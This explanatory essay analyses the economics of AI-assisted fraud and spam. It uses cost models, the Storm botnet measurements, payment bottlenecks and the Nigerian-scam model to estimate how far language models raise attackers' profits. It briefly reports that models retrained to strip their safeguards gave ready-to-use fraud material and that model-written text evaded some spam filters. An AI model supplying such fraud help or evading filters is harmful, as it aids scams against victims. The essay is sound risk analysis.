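# Attacker economics and the limits of AI misuse uplift

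## How cost, skill and reach limit an attack

Attacker economics is the study of attacks on computers and their users as business ventures, with costs, success rates, revenues and competitors. It covers frauds such as phishing and romance scams as well as technical crimes such as ransomware. For instance, *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, examines what infrastructure a cybercrime needs to get started, what keeps newcomers out, how the crime scales and what eventually stops its growth.

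Uplift is the increase that AI causes in the number, success rate or harm of attacks. It is measured against a baseline, which is an estimate of those same quantities if attackers did not use AI. The baseline is well above zero, since criminals wrote, copied and bought scam messages long before language models existed. A scam email written by a model is therefore evidence that someone used AI, but it may not be evidence of uplift.

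Language models can now write a fluent, persuasive scam message in most languages for almost nothing. This need not produce more victims, because a scam needs more than a message. A fraudster whose mail never gets past the filters, or who has no bank account to receive the money, gains little from better prose. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2014) observes that most of the internet's users (two billion, by his count) ignore most security advice, yet most of them escape regular harm. He argues that if attacks really cost nothing, criminals would attack every target all the time, and it would be hard to explain why there is so little spam. He concludes that cost is the main limit on attackers.

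### One fraud, from the target list to the money

In a hypothetical fraud, a criminal sends a message to 100,000 addresses in the name of a well-known company, asking each recipient for $1,000 on a false pretext. The criminal has to pay for the contact list, the sending, and the false identities and web pages behind the message, which providers close when they notice them. A fifth of the addresses are dead, and filters stop three-quarters of the remaining messages, so 20,000 people see the message. Of these, 1%, or 200 people, answer. Labour is now the main cost, because someone has to talk to all 200. Nine in ten of them drop out, and the other 20 pay.

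Cash-out, the step that turns stolen access, data or transfers into money the criminal can keep, also has a cost and a failure rate. If banks block or reverse half of the 20 payments, and the people who lend their accounts to the scheme keep a tenth of the rest, the criminal receives $9,000 of the $20,000 that victims sent.

Researchers divide this chain into different stages. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides a fraud into planning, reconnaissance, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling, with no separate stage for cash-out. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), a study of nine fraud communities on the darknet forum Dread, lists six stages: technical capability, stolen data, technique, forged identity, execution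 and "extraction", which covers laundering and cash-out. A test that leaves out this last stage cannot show whether AI makes it easier.

The basic account of such a venture fits on one line:

profit = n(pG − c) − F

Here n is the number of targets the criminal approaches and p is the conversion rate, the share of those targets who pay or are compromised. G is the average amount the criminal keeps per success, c is the cost per target, and F is the fixed cost of setting up. In the invented fraud, p is 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%, and G is $450. If c is five cents and F is $2,000, the criminal makes 100,000 × ($0.09 − $0.05) − $2,000 = $2,000.

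Herley's own, simpler condition is that an attack's expected gain must exceed its cost. He averages the gain over all attempts, including failures, and includes in the cost finding victims and monetising access to them. Attacks that look easy in a single case often fail this test. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank account that anyone can get into if they know the name of the owner's dog. Learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

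Ignoring F, an attack is profitable only if p is greater than c/G. At five cents a target, the invented fraud needs one success in 9,000 approaches. If each target took $20 of somebody's time, it would need about one in 22. Herley calls cheap, one-to-many attacks scalable because doubling the number of targets adds very little cost, and he points out that most types of attack are not scalable. An attacker who has to work on each person needs a way to pick out viable targets, those who would yield a profit if attacked, and this gets harder as viable targets get rarer.

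Suppose a perfect message replaces one that cost $100 to write, which was counted in F. If the only change is that the writing is now free, the profit rises from $2,000 to $2,100. If the better wording instead doubles p, the profit rises to $11,000, provided that the criminal has accounts to receive 40 payments instead of 20. The uplift from better writing therefore depends on how bad the old message was and whether the criminal can collect the extra payments.

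### What holds an attack back

In a cost-bound attack, criminals already know what to do, but the labour or money that each target takes limits them. Frauds that depend on long conversations are the obvious example. The work need not be difficult. *Crime is boring* argues that cybercrime has become an industry in which low-paid contractors do tedious maintenance and infrastructure jobs. Cheap AI labour should help most directly with cost-bound attacks, because it lowers c for people who already carry them out.

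Few people can carry out a skill-bound attack, such as one that requires finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software. AI relieves this limit only if it supplies the missing ability. Cybercrime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of criminal tools, access and support, is an alternative to AI that already lets buyers get by with little skill. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, describes a spammer who advertises replica handbags on Twitter. The spammer mostly combines the services of others, who register the fake accounts in bulk, solve the puzzles meant to keep out bots, host the website, process the card payment and ship the bag.

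An attack is distribution-bound when access to victims or audiences limits it. Filters block the messages, platforms ban the accounts, or the accounts get no followers. The attacker can already produce more text than anyone will see, so using AI to produce more doesn't increase the number of readers.

The need to cash out can limit an attack of any class. The best worked example, the theft of bank passwords from US consumers around 2010, is old and narrow, but it shows the mechanism clearly. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) observe that a bank can reverse a transfer that needs only a password. The thief therefore needs a money mule, a person who receives stolen money in their bank account and passes it on. In the paper's example, the thief moves $9,000 from the victim to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 to the thief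 through a service that cannot reverse the payment. When the fraud is discovered, the bank refunds the victim and reverses the first transfer, leaving the mule $8,100 short while the thief keeps the money.

Most mules handled a single transfer. One botnet (a network of hijacked computers) was collecting about 300,000 bank passwords a year, so using them all would have required about 300,000 mules. Florêncio and Herley cite an estimate by the network company Cisco that up to 10,000 credentials were stolen for each one that mules could handle. The low price of stolen credentials is further evidence that mules were scarce. Sellers charged 5% of the account balance or less, leaving at least 95% for whoever could empty the account. Because of this shortage, a tool that stole twice as many passwords would have added almost nothing to the amount of money stolen.

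More recent work suggests that this asymmetry has survived. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, He and Loh (2026), who work on fraud at the ride-hailing company Grab, argue that organised fraudsters cannot operate at scale, keep costs low and disperse their cash-out all at the same time. Scripts and fake accounts get cheaper per unit as an operation grows, but merchant accounts, bank cards and mules do not. Each of these needs its own identity check or recruit, so fraudsters reuse a few of them. In a real case of promotion abuse, a warning sign that was right only 16% of the time by itself was right more than 91% of the time when He and Loh looked for the payees around whom it clustered. They acknowledge that the argument is weaker where cryptocurrency exchanges with lax controls or automated resale of digital goods can make cash-out scale too.

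Cost-bound, skill-bound and distribution-bound are a working classification, and an attack can move from one class to another. When a specialist starts renting out a tool, attackers who lacked the skill are limited by the price instead. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of online anonymous markets, argues that outsourcing in general lowers the barriers for aspiring criminals. A better spam filter can turn a cost-bound fraud into a distribution-bound one overnight. The same crime can also be cost-bound for an experienced gang and skill-bound for a beginner.

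### Cost shares and the narrowest stage

Suppose labour makes up 80% of the cost of an attack and AI does all of it for free. An attack that cost $100 now costs $20, so it is five times cheaper. Further improvements in the AI can't reduce the cost any more, because the remaining $20 goes on things other than labour. If AI takes over only the writing, and writing is 5% of the cost, then $100 falls to $95. In general, removing a share s of the cost makes an attack at most 1/(1 − s) times cheaper. If AI does only nine-tenths of the labour in the first example, the cost falls to $28 and the attack is about 3.6 times cheaper instead of five.

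When margins are thin, a small cut in costs can raise profit substantially. In slides on the programmes that sold goods through spam, Savage (2013) puts direct costs at 70.8%, indirect costs at 12.8% and profit at 16.3%, apparently as shares of revenue. Cutting such a business's costs by 5% would raise its profit by about a quarter. Criminals therefore have a reason to adopt AI even where it changes little for victims.

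Cost shares also leave out capacity. Imagine a gang whose drafting, delivery and cash-out can each support a certain number of completed frauds a week (all the figures are invented):

| Situation | Drafting | Delivery | Cash-out | Completed frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| AI does the drafting | 4,000 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| The gang also doubles its receiving accounts | 4,000 | 100 | 120 | 100 |

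The AI raises drafting capacity a hundredfold, but completed frauds rise by only half because cash-out now has the lowest capacity of any stage. Once the gang finds more accounts, delivery becomes the limit. If cash-out capacity had been 30 from the start, the AI would have added no completed frauds.

This picture is a little too rigid, because a surplus at one stage lets criminals be more selective at the next. Florêncio and Herley expect thieves with more passwords than mules to empty only the most promising accounts, which raises G even though the number of thefts stays the same. AI might also increase capacity at the later stages, for example by helping to recruit mules.

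Criminals on Dread rarely mention AI when discussing banks or laundering. Sundriyal and colleagues found AI terms in 1.04% of posts and comments in the hacking community, compared with 0.05% in the one on banks and 0.04% in the one on laundering. The last two figures represent three and five mentions, and the first mentions came 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release, respectively. Criminals may use AI tools without mentioning them. But the laundering community gets more comments per post than the communities for any other stage, so a general lack of conversation probably doesn't explain why AI comes up so rarely there.

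### Existing criminals, newcomers and newly profitable victims

Uplift can take three forms. Existing criminals may approach more targets, which raises n. People who could not previously mount the attack may start, because F has fallen or because AI makes up for skill they lack. Criminals may also pursue victims who were previously not worth the trouble. For example, at a conversion rate of 5% and $20 of work per target, a criminal needs to keep more than $400 per success to make a profit. If the work falls to $2 per target, that threshold drops to $40.

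Risk models usually include volume uplift (more attempts), efficacy uplift (a higher chance of success) and target uplift (more valuable or better-defended victims). *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calculates volume uplift by multiplying the number of actors by the attempts each makes, then dividing the total with AI by the total without it. Suppose existing criminals double their attempts and the number of criminals grows by half. Attempts triple if the newcomers are as active as existing criminals, but harm triples only if the newcomers are also as skilled.

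How much AI helps newcomers depends largely on whether a lack of knowledge was holding them back. Mai and colleagues asked fourteen language models for help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, and graded the answers from one to six. In 67.5% of cases the model refused or gave no more than a basic web search would, and in 88.5% it refused or produced only generic material. Models retrained to remove their safeguards gave ready-to-use material or better 22.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% across all the tests. Web search is a sensible baseline for information but a narrow one for uplift as a whole. The tests covered only text answers, and an AI agent that carries out the steps itself saves labour even for a criminal who already knows how to do them.

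The claim that AI makes more victims profitable to attack rests so far more on argument than on counts of attacks. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley reasoned that an attacker who spends effort on each person must find people worth more than the average. Reducing the cost of that effort makes less valuable victims worth attacking. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) applies the same reasoning to software. Obscure programs are less well protected, but attackers have concentrated on products with very many users because a flaw in a program with a few hundred downloads could not repay the cost of finding it. Language models could make such flaws profitable if they cut that cost far enough.

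The total income from attacks does not rise in proportion to the number of attackers. Florêncio and Herley describe password theft as a business with no barrier to entry, which newcomers keep joining until the average return is no better than elsewhere. In their account, newcomers also shrink the total amount available to steal, because banks and browser makers respond to the extra attacks.

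## Bulk email spam

Bulk spam is unsolicited email sent to millions of addresses at once, usually to sell something or to infect the recipient's computer. Senders use one text, with small automatic variations, for the whole mailing, so the writing cost per message was close to zero long before language models existed. The other costs are unusually well documented because, between 2008 and 2012, researchers based mainly at the University of California, San Diego, measured most stages of the business, from the computers that sent the mail to the banks that handled the payments.

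### The Storm experiment

Spammers don't publish their conversion rates. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured them without sending additional spam, by altering a small part of the mail that the Storm botnet was already sending. Storm's master servers gave the orders, its worker machines sent the email, and its proxy machines passed orders and reports between the two. The researchers infected eight virtual machines, which Storm then used as proxies. Their software intercepted orders to the workers connected to these proxies and replaced the links in the spam with links to websites the researchers controlled. It also added test accounts to the mailing lists so that the researchers could see which messages reached an inbox.

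One of these websites was a close copy of the online pharmacy that Storm advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but the checkout button led to an error page, so a "sale" in this study is an attempt to pay. Two other campaigns invited people to download a fake postcard program. Storm's version infected the computer, while the researchers' version only reported that someone had run it. The researchers argued that this reduced harm, since the same people would otherwise have received the same spam with dangerous links.

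The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008:

| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The visit count excludes visits the researchers attributed to automated crawlers, such as the ones security companies use to inspect links. The table has no row for messages that reached an inbox, because the researchers could observe this only in their own test accounts. Gmail let about one pharmacy message in 15,000 into the inbox, Yahoo about one in 58,000 and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at the researchers' department let through about one in 760.

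The 28 shopping baskets totaled $2,731.88, an average of nearly $100, and all but one were for male-enhancement products. Each sale took about 12.4 million emails. The malware campaigns did much better, with one infection per 265,000 postcard emails and one per 178,000 April Fool's emails, presumably because people are more willing to run a free program than to pay for pills.

Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against using these rates to justify assumptions about other campaigns. They call their results a single data point, and other products and tactics would give different results. The count of 28 sales is also small enough that chance alone could plausibly have produced anything from about 19 to 40. The study is more useful for showing how the costs are structured, because the differences there are too large for that uncertainty to matter.

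### Renting a botnet or owning one

The campaign brought in $2,731.88 from 347.6 million emails, or $7.86 per million. The reported retail price of spam delivery at the time was just under $80 per million. At $80, a spammer who rented delivery would have spent about $27,800 to take in $2,732.

Even that overstates the sender's income, because most spammers worked for a commission on each sale from an affiliate programme, a business that runs the online shop, takes the payments and ships the goods. If the programme kept half the revenue, the sender earned $3.93 per million emails, and delivery would have had to be about 20 times cheaper for the sender to break even.

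Storm nevertheless kept sending pharmacy spam, which suggests that it was profitable for someone. Kanich and colleagues inferred that the botnet's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves and so did not pay the retail price for delivery. The campaign's target addresses were distributed across email domains in virtually the same way as those of the campaigns that spread Storm's own malware, which only the owners had a reason to run. Both sets of address lists also included addresses that Storm had harvested from infected computers. The smaller campaigns that Storm carried, which may have been the work of paying customers, had neither feature. If so, the main cost of delivery was the labour of building and maintaining the botnet, which the researchers guessed cost as much as two or three good programmers.

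The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of Storm's workers. Scaling up their observations, they calculated that the pharmacy campaign would have sold roughly $3.5 million worth of goods a year, with half going to the botnet's owners. They called this extrapolation dangerous, and later evidence suggests that their caution was justified. In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues analysed the leaked databases of three pharmacy programmes with combined sales of more than $185 million. One of these, SpamIt, specialised in email spam, and in almost three years of records it paid Storm's operator only $169,000 for advertising its sites directly. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the operator may have earned more from other programmes or from renting out the botnet, but it doesn't support a figure of $1.75 million a year.

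The leaked records also show that the top 10% of affiliates brought in 75–90% of each programme's revenue. The median affiliate of GlavMed, a programme open to anyone, earned $292 a year in commissions.

### The banks behind the pills

In 2011, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the rest of the chain in *Click Trajectories*. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam, identified the shops behind them and placed more than 100 orders for pills, replica watches and pirated software. For 76 purchases they could see which bank received the money for the merchant, and there were only 13 such banks. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for over 95% of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam.

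A supplier's large market share doesn't by itself make it a bottleneck. A single Russian registrar had registered almost 40% of the web domains in the spam, but a spammer could replace a blocked domain for less than a dollar. Hijacked computers in Asia, which could host a site, cost $5–10 per thousand. But a new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks of checks, and few banks knowingly accepted this kind of business. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months, during which many programmes switched banks but only one previously unseen bank appeared.

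They suggested that American card issuers refuse to settle certain payments with the banks on such a list. Brand owners and the card networks instead went after individual merchant accounts. A test purchase reveals the account, the brand owner complains to the card network, and the network threatens the merchant's bank with fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 pharmacy and software programmes through two years of test orders and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

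However, programmes often found another account. The researchers compared what happened to later orders after an account fell out of use, depending on whether the account had drawn a complaint. The programme's next successful payment went through a different bank in 69% of cases with a complaint and 45% of cases without one. Among software sellers, no later order succeeded in 6 of 16 cases with a complaint and 8 of 44 without. For pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so complaints did not make pharmacies more likely to stop taking cards altogether.

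The software sellers fared worse because one large manufacturer filed complaints against every programme and every replacement account. Several programmes closed, and users of Russian-language forums said the trade was finished. A Latvian bank that many of these sellers used collapsed at about the same time, so the complaints may not have been the only cause. Two programmes survived by removing that manufacturer's products from their shops, so it had no grounds to complain.

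Pharmacies could adapt more easily, but they faced fines and lost orders. A programme manager quoted by Krebs on Security (2012) said Visa had begun fining merchants $25,000 for every domain that offered brands such as Viagra. A programme that lost its account could also lose the money its bank was holding back against refunds, which in many cases exceeded $1 million. To keep out test buyers, some pharmacies demanded scans of identity documents, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were now going through. Others disguised their transactions. In 2010 about 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 close to 70% were coded as cosmetics, groceries or something else.

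Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, wrote in a comment on the Krebs article that sales fell by an order of magnitude when a programme lost Visa and MasterCard, because American customers would not use other payment methods. He made exceptions for frightened victims, as in ransomware, and for buyers who badly want a product such as oxycodone.

There is less evidence on whether this reduced spam. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) had already objected that spammers tend to recover from such disruptions and that a significant portion of spam doesn't directly sell goods. Krebs on Security's *PharmaLeaks* (June 2012) reported that spam's share of all email had fallen to historic lows but had been rising slowly since April. By 2016 specialists were selling "bullet-proof" card processing to merchants of counterfeit goods, and a USENIX talk that year described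 these services as essential to the merchants' profits. The account closures made payment more expensive and less reliable, but they did not end the business.

### What AI text changes

AI could help a bulk spammer by making the copy cheaper to write, getting more of the mail past filters, or persuading more of the people who read it.

Using a model to write the copy saves spammers very little. If a writer had charged $1,000 for the text of Storm's pharmacy campaign, which sent 347.6 million emails, the writing would have cost $2.88 per million emails, compared with $80 for rented delivery. Storm's software already filled in templates from word lists, so every recipient got a slightly different message. Having a model rewrite each email separately would add a cost. In one laboratory test, rewriting cost 0.17 cents per email, or $1,700 per million, more than 20 times the price of delivery.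 Cheaper models reduce this cost, and so does sending each rewrite to many people. At 1,000 recipients per version, it drops to $1.70 per million.

AI text therefore has to pay for itself through extra sales. For rented delivery to break even on the 2008 figures, the sender would need the following, assuming the same average basket and a price of $80 per million:

| Sender's share of each sale | Sales needed (actual: 28) | Rise in conversion |
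|---|---|---|
| 100% | 285 | 10 times |
| 50% | 570 | 20 times |
| 40% | 713 | 25 times |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since the commissions in the leaked databases were typically 30–40%. A botnet owner faces no such threshold, and almost all of the gain from any improvement is profit.

Better persuasion alone seems unlikely to produce a rise of this size. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, an experiment with 7,700 participants, found that emails tailored to each recipient had almost three times the click rate of generic ones. The gain was consistent whether people or models had written the generic emails, which suggests that having a model write a generic message makes little difference to clicks. Even if bulk spam could triple its clicks, and purchases rose in proportion, the pharmacy campaign would have earned $23.58 per million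 emails, far below the price of delivery. A better email also can't do much after the click, when only one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy site tried to buy anything.

Filter evasion could matter much more, because so little spam gets through now. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) quotes a 99.9% detection rate for Google, which means one spam message in 1,000 gets through. If new wording cut that rate to 99%, ten times as many spam messages would reach the inbox. A cut to 97.5% would produce the 25-fold rise in the table, provided that the additional readers were as likely to buy as the existing ones.

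Responses to the Storm campaigns also suggest that filtering matters more than persuasion. Response rates differed greatly between countries, but mostly by a similar factor for pills and for fake postcards. Kanich and colleagues concluded that the differences came largely from the quality of filtering and from user education, and much less from local interest in the offer.

In experiments, AI text sometimes gets past spam filters easily. In the same test that measured the cost of rewriting, the open-source filter SpamAssassin let through up to 73.7% of spam that a language model had modified. A simpler method that swapped words using a dictionary succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. In another experiment, 99 of 100 malicious emails written with a model's help evaded the filters on real campus networks.

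These results are weak evidence about mailings of millions. A hundred emails is too few to attract the attention a large campaign gets, and mail providers check more than wording. Of the Storm workers that reported deliveries, 81% appeared on a single widely used blacklist of spam-sending machines. Those added after they had started work typically lasted about an hour and a half before being listed. Hotmail refused most of Storm's mail on arrival, whereas Gmail accepted a good deal of it and then moved it to the junk folder. Better wording might help emails avoid the junk folder, but it doesn't help a sender whose address is already on a blacklist.

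Spammers have adopted AI anyway. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports a study by the email-security company Barracuda, Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The researchers ran AI-text detectors on emails from February 2022 to April 2025 and measured the detectors' false-positive rate on messages sent before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. By April 2025, AI had generated 51% of the spam, compared with 14% of the emails that impersonate a colleague or business partner to obtain a payment.

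The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors than the others, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message, which Barracuda interprets as attackers testing which wording gets past defences and attracts more clicks. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told TechRepublic (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that attackers were mainly using AI to evade filters and remove mistakes.

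That is a plausible reading of the motive, but the study included only emails that Barracuda had detected, so it can't show whether the evasion works. The true share of AI-written spam is higher than 51% if AI text evades filters better than human text does, and lower if it is easier to catch. The percentage also doesn't measure volume, so models could write half of all spam without anyone receiving more of it.

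More recent reporting suggests that AI has some effect on filters. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) describes security teams that see thousands of warning signs, such as file fingerprints, only once, which makes blocklists and earlier sightings less useful. It doesn't count how many more messages arrived, though. A direct test would send human-written and AI-written versions of the same spam from the same machines and compare how many reach the inbox.

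If AI raised a pharmacy spammer's orders tenfold, the programme would have to process ten times as many card payments. GlavMed and SpamIt, two programmes with the same owner, used 21 payment providers in the years *PharmaLeaks* covers, and almost half never handled a significant volume, most likely because of limits on risk. Spam that spreads malware needs no merchant account, so better evasion would be worth more to its senders than to anyone selling pills.

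## Advance-fee fraud and the cost of answering replies

In an advance-fee fraud, the victim pays a fee to obtain something worth much more, such as a share of a hidden fortune, and never receives it. The first email is ordinary bulk spam and costs the sender almost nothing. The expense begins when people reply, because someone has to correspond with each of them and most never pay. The fraud is therefore a cost-bound attack. Herley describes it as a scalable campaign that turns into non-scalable manipulation after the first message.

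Defenders who posed as victims have collected some data on how much correspondence a scam takes. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, analysed five months of email between real scammers and a system that used ChatGPT to write the victim's side. The system wrote to 2,638 known scam addresses and got answers from 1,285. These conversations averaged 13.4 messages over 10.6 days, with medians of 9 messages and 4.4 days. The scammer wrote about seven messages in an average conversation, which would cost about $1.80 in labour at five minutes a message and $3 an hour (both invented figures). Scammers who paste in prepared text would spend less, and a sceptical real person would probably drop out sooner than a fake victim who plays along.

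### Choosing whom to answer

Herley's 2012 paper *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* describes the scammer's problem as sorting people into two groups. Suppose he can reach N people, of whom M are viable targets, so the victim density d is M/N. A viable target always pays if pursued, leaving him a net profit of G. Anyone else pays nothing, so pursuing them loses him C, the cost of the conversation. Even a millionaire is not viable if they never send money, and neither is someone whose bank reverses the payment.

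The scammer can't see who is viable, but some people look more promising than others. His true positive rate, tp, is the share of viable people he pursues. His false positive rate, fp, is the share of non-viable people he pursues. He therefore gains G from each of d·tp·N people and loses C on each of (1 − d)·fp·N people, so his expected return is:

return = (d·tp·G − (1 − d)·fp·C)·N

If he pursues everyone, tp and fp both equal 1. The return is then positive only if d·G exceeds (1 − d)·C, which rearranges to:

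d > C/(G + C)

For example, if 1% of people are viable, G has to be more than 99 times C.

When this condition fails, he has to be selective. Imagine that he ranks everyone by how promising they look and works down the list. At first tp rises quickly compared with fp, but the further he goes, the more non-viable people he adds for each viable one. Each extra step gains him d·G·N times the increase in tp and costs him (1 − d)·C·N times the increase in fp. He makes the most money by stopping where these are equal:

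(increase in tp)/(increase in fp) = ((1 − d)/d)·(C/G)

The left-hand side is the slope of the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots tp against fp. The right-hand side is the optimal slope. A high optimal slope means the scammer should stop near the top of his list. The best stopping point is the person whose chance of paying has fallen to C/(G + C), which is one in 21 if G is 20 times C.

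A tenfold drop in the density of viable people can reduce the number of victims by much more than tenfold. In one of Herley's examples, G is nine times C, and the scammer's ranking places a randomly chosen viable person above a randomly chosen non-viable one 90% of the time. If 10% of people are viable, the best strategy is to pursue 82% of them, along with 18% of everyone else. If only 1% are viable, the best strategy is to pursue 34% of them and 1.3% of everyone else, and the number of victims falls about 24-fold.

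When viable people are rare, even a very good test selects mostly people who aren't viable. Herley later gave the example of mammograms, which in one study caught about 94% of cancers and raised false alarms for about 6.5% of healthy women. Suppose a scammer could spot viable people equally well, and one person in 10,000 is viable. From a million people, he would select 94 who are viable and about 65,000 who are not, so about one conversation in 690 would lead to a payment.

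### An email designed to put people off

Herley found that 51% of the scam emails catalogued on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named other West African countries. This is odd because many people associate Nigeria with this fraud, and the scammers could claim to be from anywhere.

Herley's explanation is that the first email filters out people who are unlikely to pay. The scammer answers nearly everyone who replies, so the wording of that email is his main chance to influence whom he ends up talking to. An absurd story repels people who would have become suspicious later, after he had spent hours on them. It also repels some people who would have paid, but he can accept that if it puts off enough of the others.

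In an invented example, a plausible email draws 1,000 replies, of which 12 lead to a payment. An implausible one draws 100 replies, of which eight lead to a payment. Each payment is $500.

| Cost of a conversation | Profit from the plausible email | Profit from the implausible email |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$4,000 | $3,000 |
| $1 | $5,000 | $3,900 |

The scammer should send the silly email if each conversation costs $10, but the plausible one if it costs $1. If Herley is right and AI makes conversations much cheaper, advance-fee emails should become more believable. That change alone would be hard to interpret, because language models also make believable emails easier to write.

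### Answering at a tenth of the cost

To see what cheaper conversations would do, start with G at 20 times C and a ranking that is 95% accurate. Herley models this by giving each person a score drawn from a normal distribution. The scores of viable and non-viable people have the same spread, but the average is about 2.33 standard deviations higher for viable people. The table shows the scammer's best strategy before and after C falls tenfold, with G unchanged:

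| Victim density | Viable people pursued | Non-viable people pursued |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68% → 93% | 3.2% → 19% |
| 0.1% | 30% → 68% | 0.22% → 3.2% |
| 0.01% | 6.6% → 30% | 0.006% → 0.22% |
| 0.001% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 0.00007% → 0.006% |

Each "after" figure from the second row down is almost the same as the "before" figure in the row above, because a tenfold cut in C changes the optimal slope by the same factor as a tenfold rise in density.

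In a population of one million where 0.1% of people are viable targets, cutting the cost of each conversation to a tenth raises the number of victims from about 302 to 681. It also raises the number of non-viable people the scammer talks to from about 2,200 to 31,800. He has 13 times as many conversations in total and spends 43% more on the failed ones, despite the lower cost of each. His profit rises about 2.7 times.

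The largest proportional increase in victims found is at the lowest density, but it involves very few people. If one person in 100,000 is a viable victim, a population of 10 million contains 100 of them, and the scammer goes from finding fewer than one to finding six or seven. Total harm depends much more on what happens to frauds that already have a fairly high victim density.

### Running out of money before the first victim

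The best strategy on average may still be too risky for someone with little money. Herley considers a scammer who starts with $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. He can make 500 attempts, and the chance that they all fail is 0.999^500, or about 61%. At $2 an attempt, he can make 5,000, and the chance that they all fail is about 0.7%.

This example somewhat overstates the danger. Herley sets G at 1,000 times C and uses the success rate at the stopping point, which is the rate for the least promising person the scammer would pursue. His average rate across everyone he pursues is higher. With the 95% ranking and one viable person in 10,000, about one attempt in 276 succeeds, and the chance of 500 straight failures is about 16%. That is still a serious risk for a beginner, who can't tell whether he has been unlucky or has picked a hopeless fraud.

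A cautious scammer may therefore require more frequent successes. In Herley's version of this rule, the scammer replaces G/C in the optimal slope with the number of attempts he is willing to make between successes. If he can afford only 20, he pursues 6.6% of viable people instead of 57%. If attempts become ten times cheaper, the same money covers 200, and the share rises to 30%. Cheaper attempts may thus help newcomers with little capital more than established gangs that can already afford a month with few successes.

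### Protection from other people's caution

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, by Florêncio and Herley, argues that when someone attacks a whole population, his profit depends on the average result across everyone he attacks. He therefore faces what economists call a sum-of-effort defence, although security specialists often assume that an attacker only has to find the weakest link. The most gullible people can escape harm because there are too few of them to cover the cost of finding them. Notes on the pair's 2011 conference talk, published on the blog rud.is, include the conclusion that "avoiding harm is less expensive than being secure."

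The same reasoning explains why people are better protected when they fall for different frauds. In one of Herley's calculations, a scammer pursues 34% of viable people when a single fraud works on all of them. If 20 frauds each work on a different twentieth of them, he pursues only 2%. But this protection depends on the cost of answering. If that cost fell tenfold, the share would rise to about 21%, even though these people would be no easier to fool.

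### What the model leaves out

Herley had no data on success rates. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* calls this perhaps the weakest point of his explanation. His count of the emails scammers sent doesn't show which ones made money. Beginners may send most of the emails that claim to come from Nigeria and rarely succeed, while a smaller number of better emails earn more.

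The same article offers simpler reasons why scammers say they are from Nigeria. The early scammers were probably Nigerians whose friends and relatives copied what had worked. Some frauds also needed local help. In one story, accomplices received an American "partner" in government offices, and one of them posed as a minister. The article suggests checking how many people who claim to be writing from Nigeria are really somewhere else. A large number would support Herley, although these scammers might also have chosen Nigeria just because it suits a tale of oil money and corruption.

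flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* goes further and calls the argument a tautology. It also objects that victims can be overconfident, and so ignore warnings from their family or bank. The second objection is the better one. If many victims have heard of the fraud but believe they can handle it, an absurd email may be a poor test of who will pay. But the argument isn't a tautology, because it makes a claim that could be false, namely that a less believable email earns more per hour of work. Nobody outside the business has been in a position to compare the two, and scammers who have done so don't publish.

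It is also doubtful that scammers find the best strategy. Herley assumes that they find it by trial and error, but his own example shows how costly mistakes can be. A scammer overestimates density tenfold and G/C fivefold, and believes his ranking is 99% accurate when it is 90% accurate. His income, relative to the cost of a conversation, is almost 7,000 times lower than he expected.

The model also assumes that only one scammer targets the victims. *Small World*, a paper from the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, finds that several attackers targeting the same population always extract less in total than one attacker would alone, and that this problem gets worse as density falls. Every scammer can get the same reduction in C, so it will probably attract competitors. If competition reduced the density for each scammer to a tenth of its previous level, it would cancel the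 effect of a tenfold cut in C on how selective he should be.

G could also fall, because the additional victims may have less money or banks may get better at stopping payments. At a density of 0.1%, if C falls tenfold but G falls fivefold, the scammer should pursue 41% of viable people instead of 68%.

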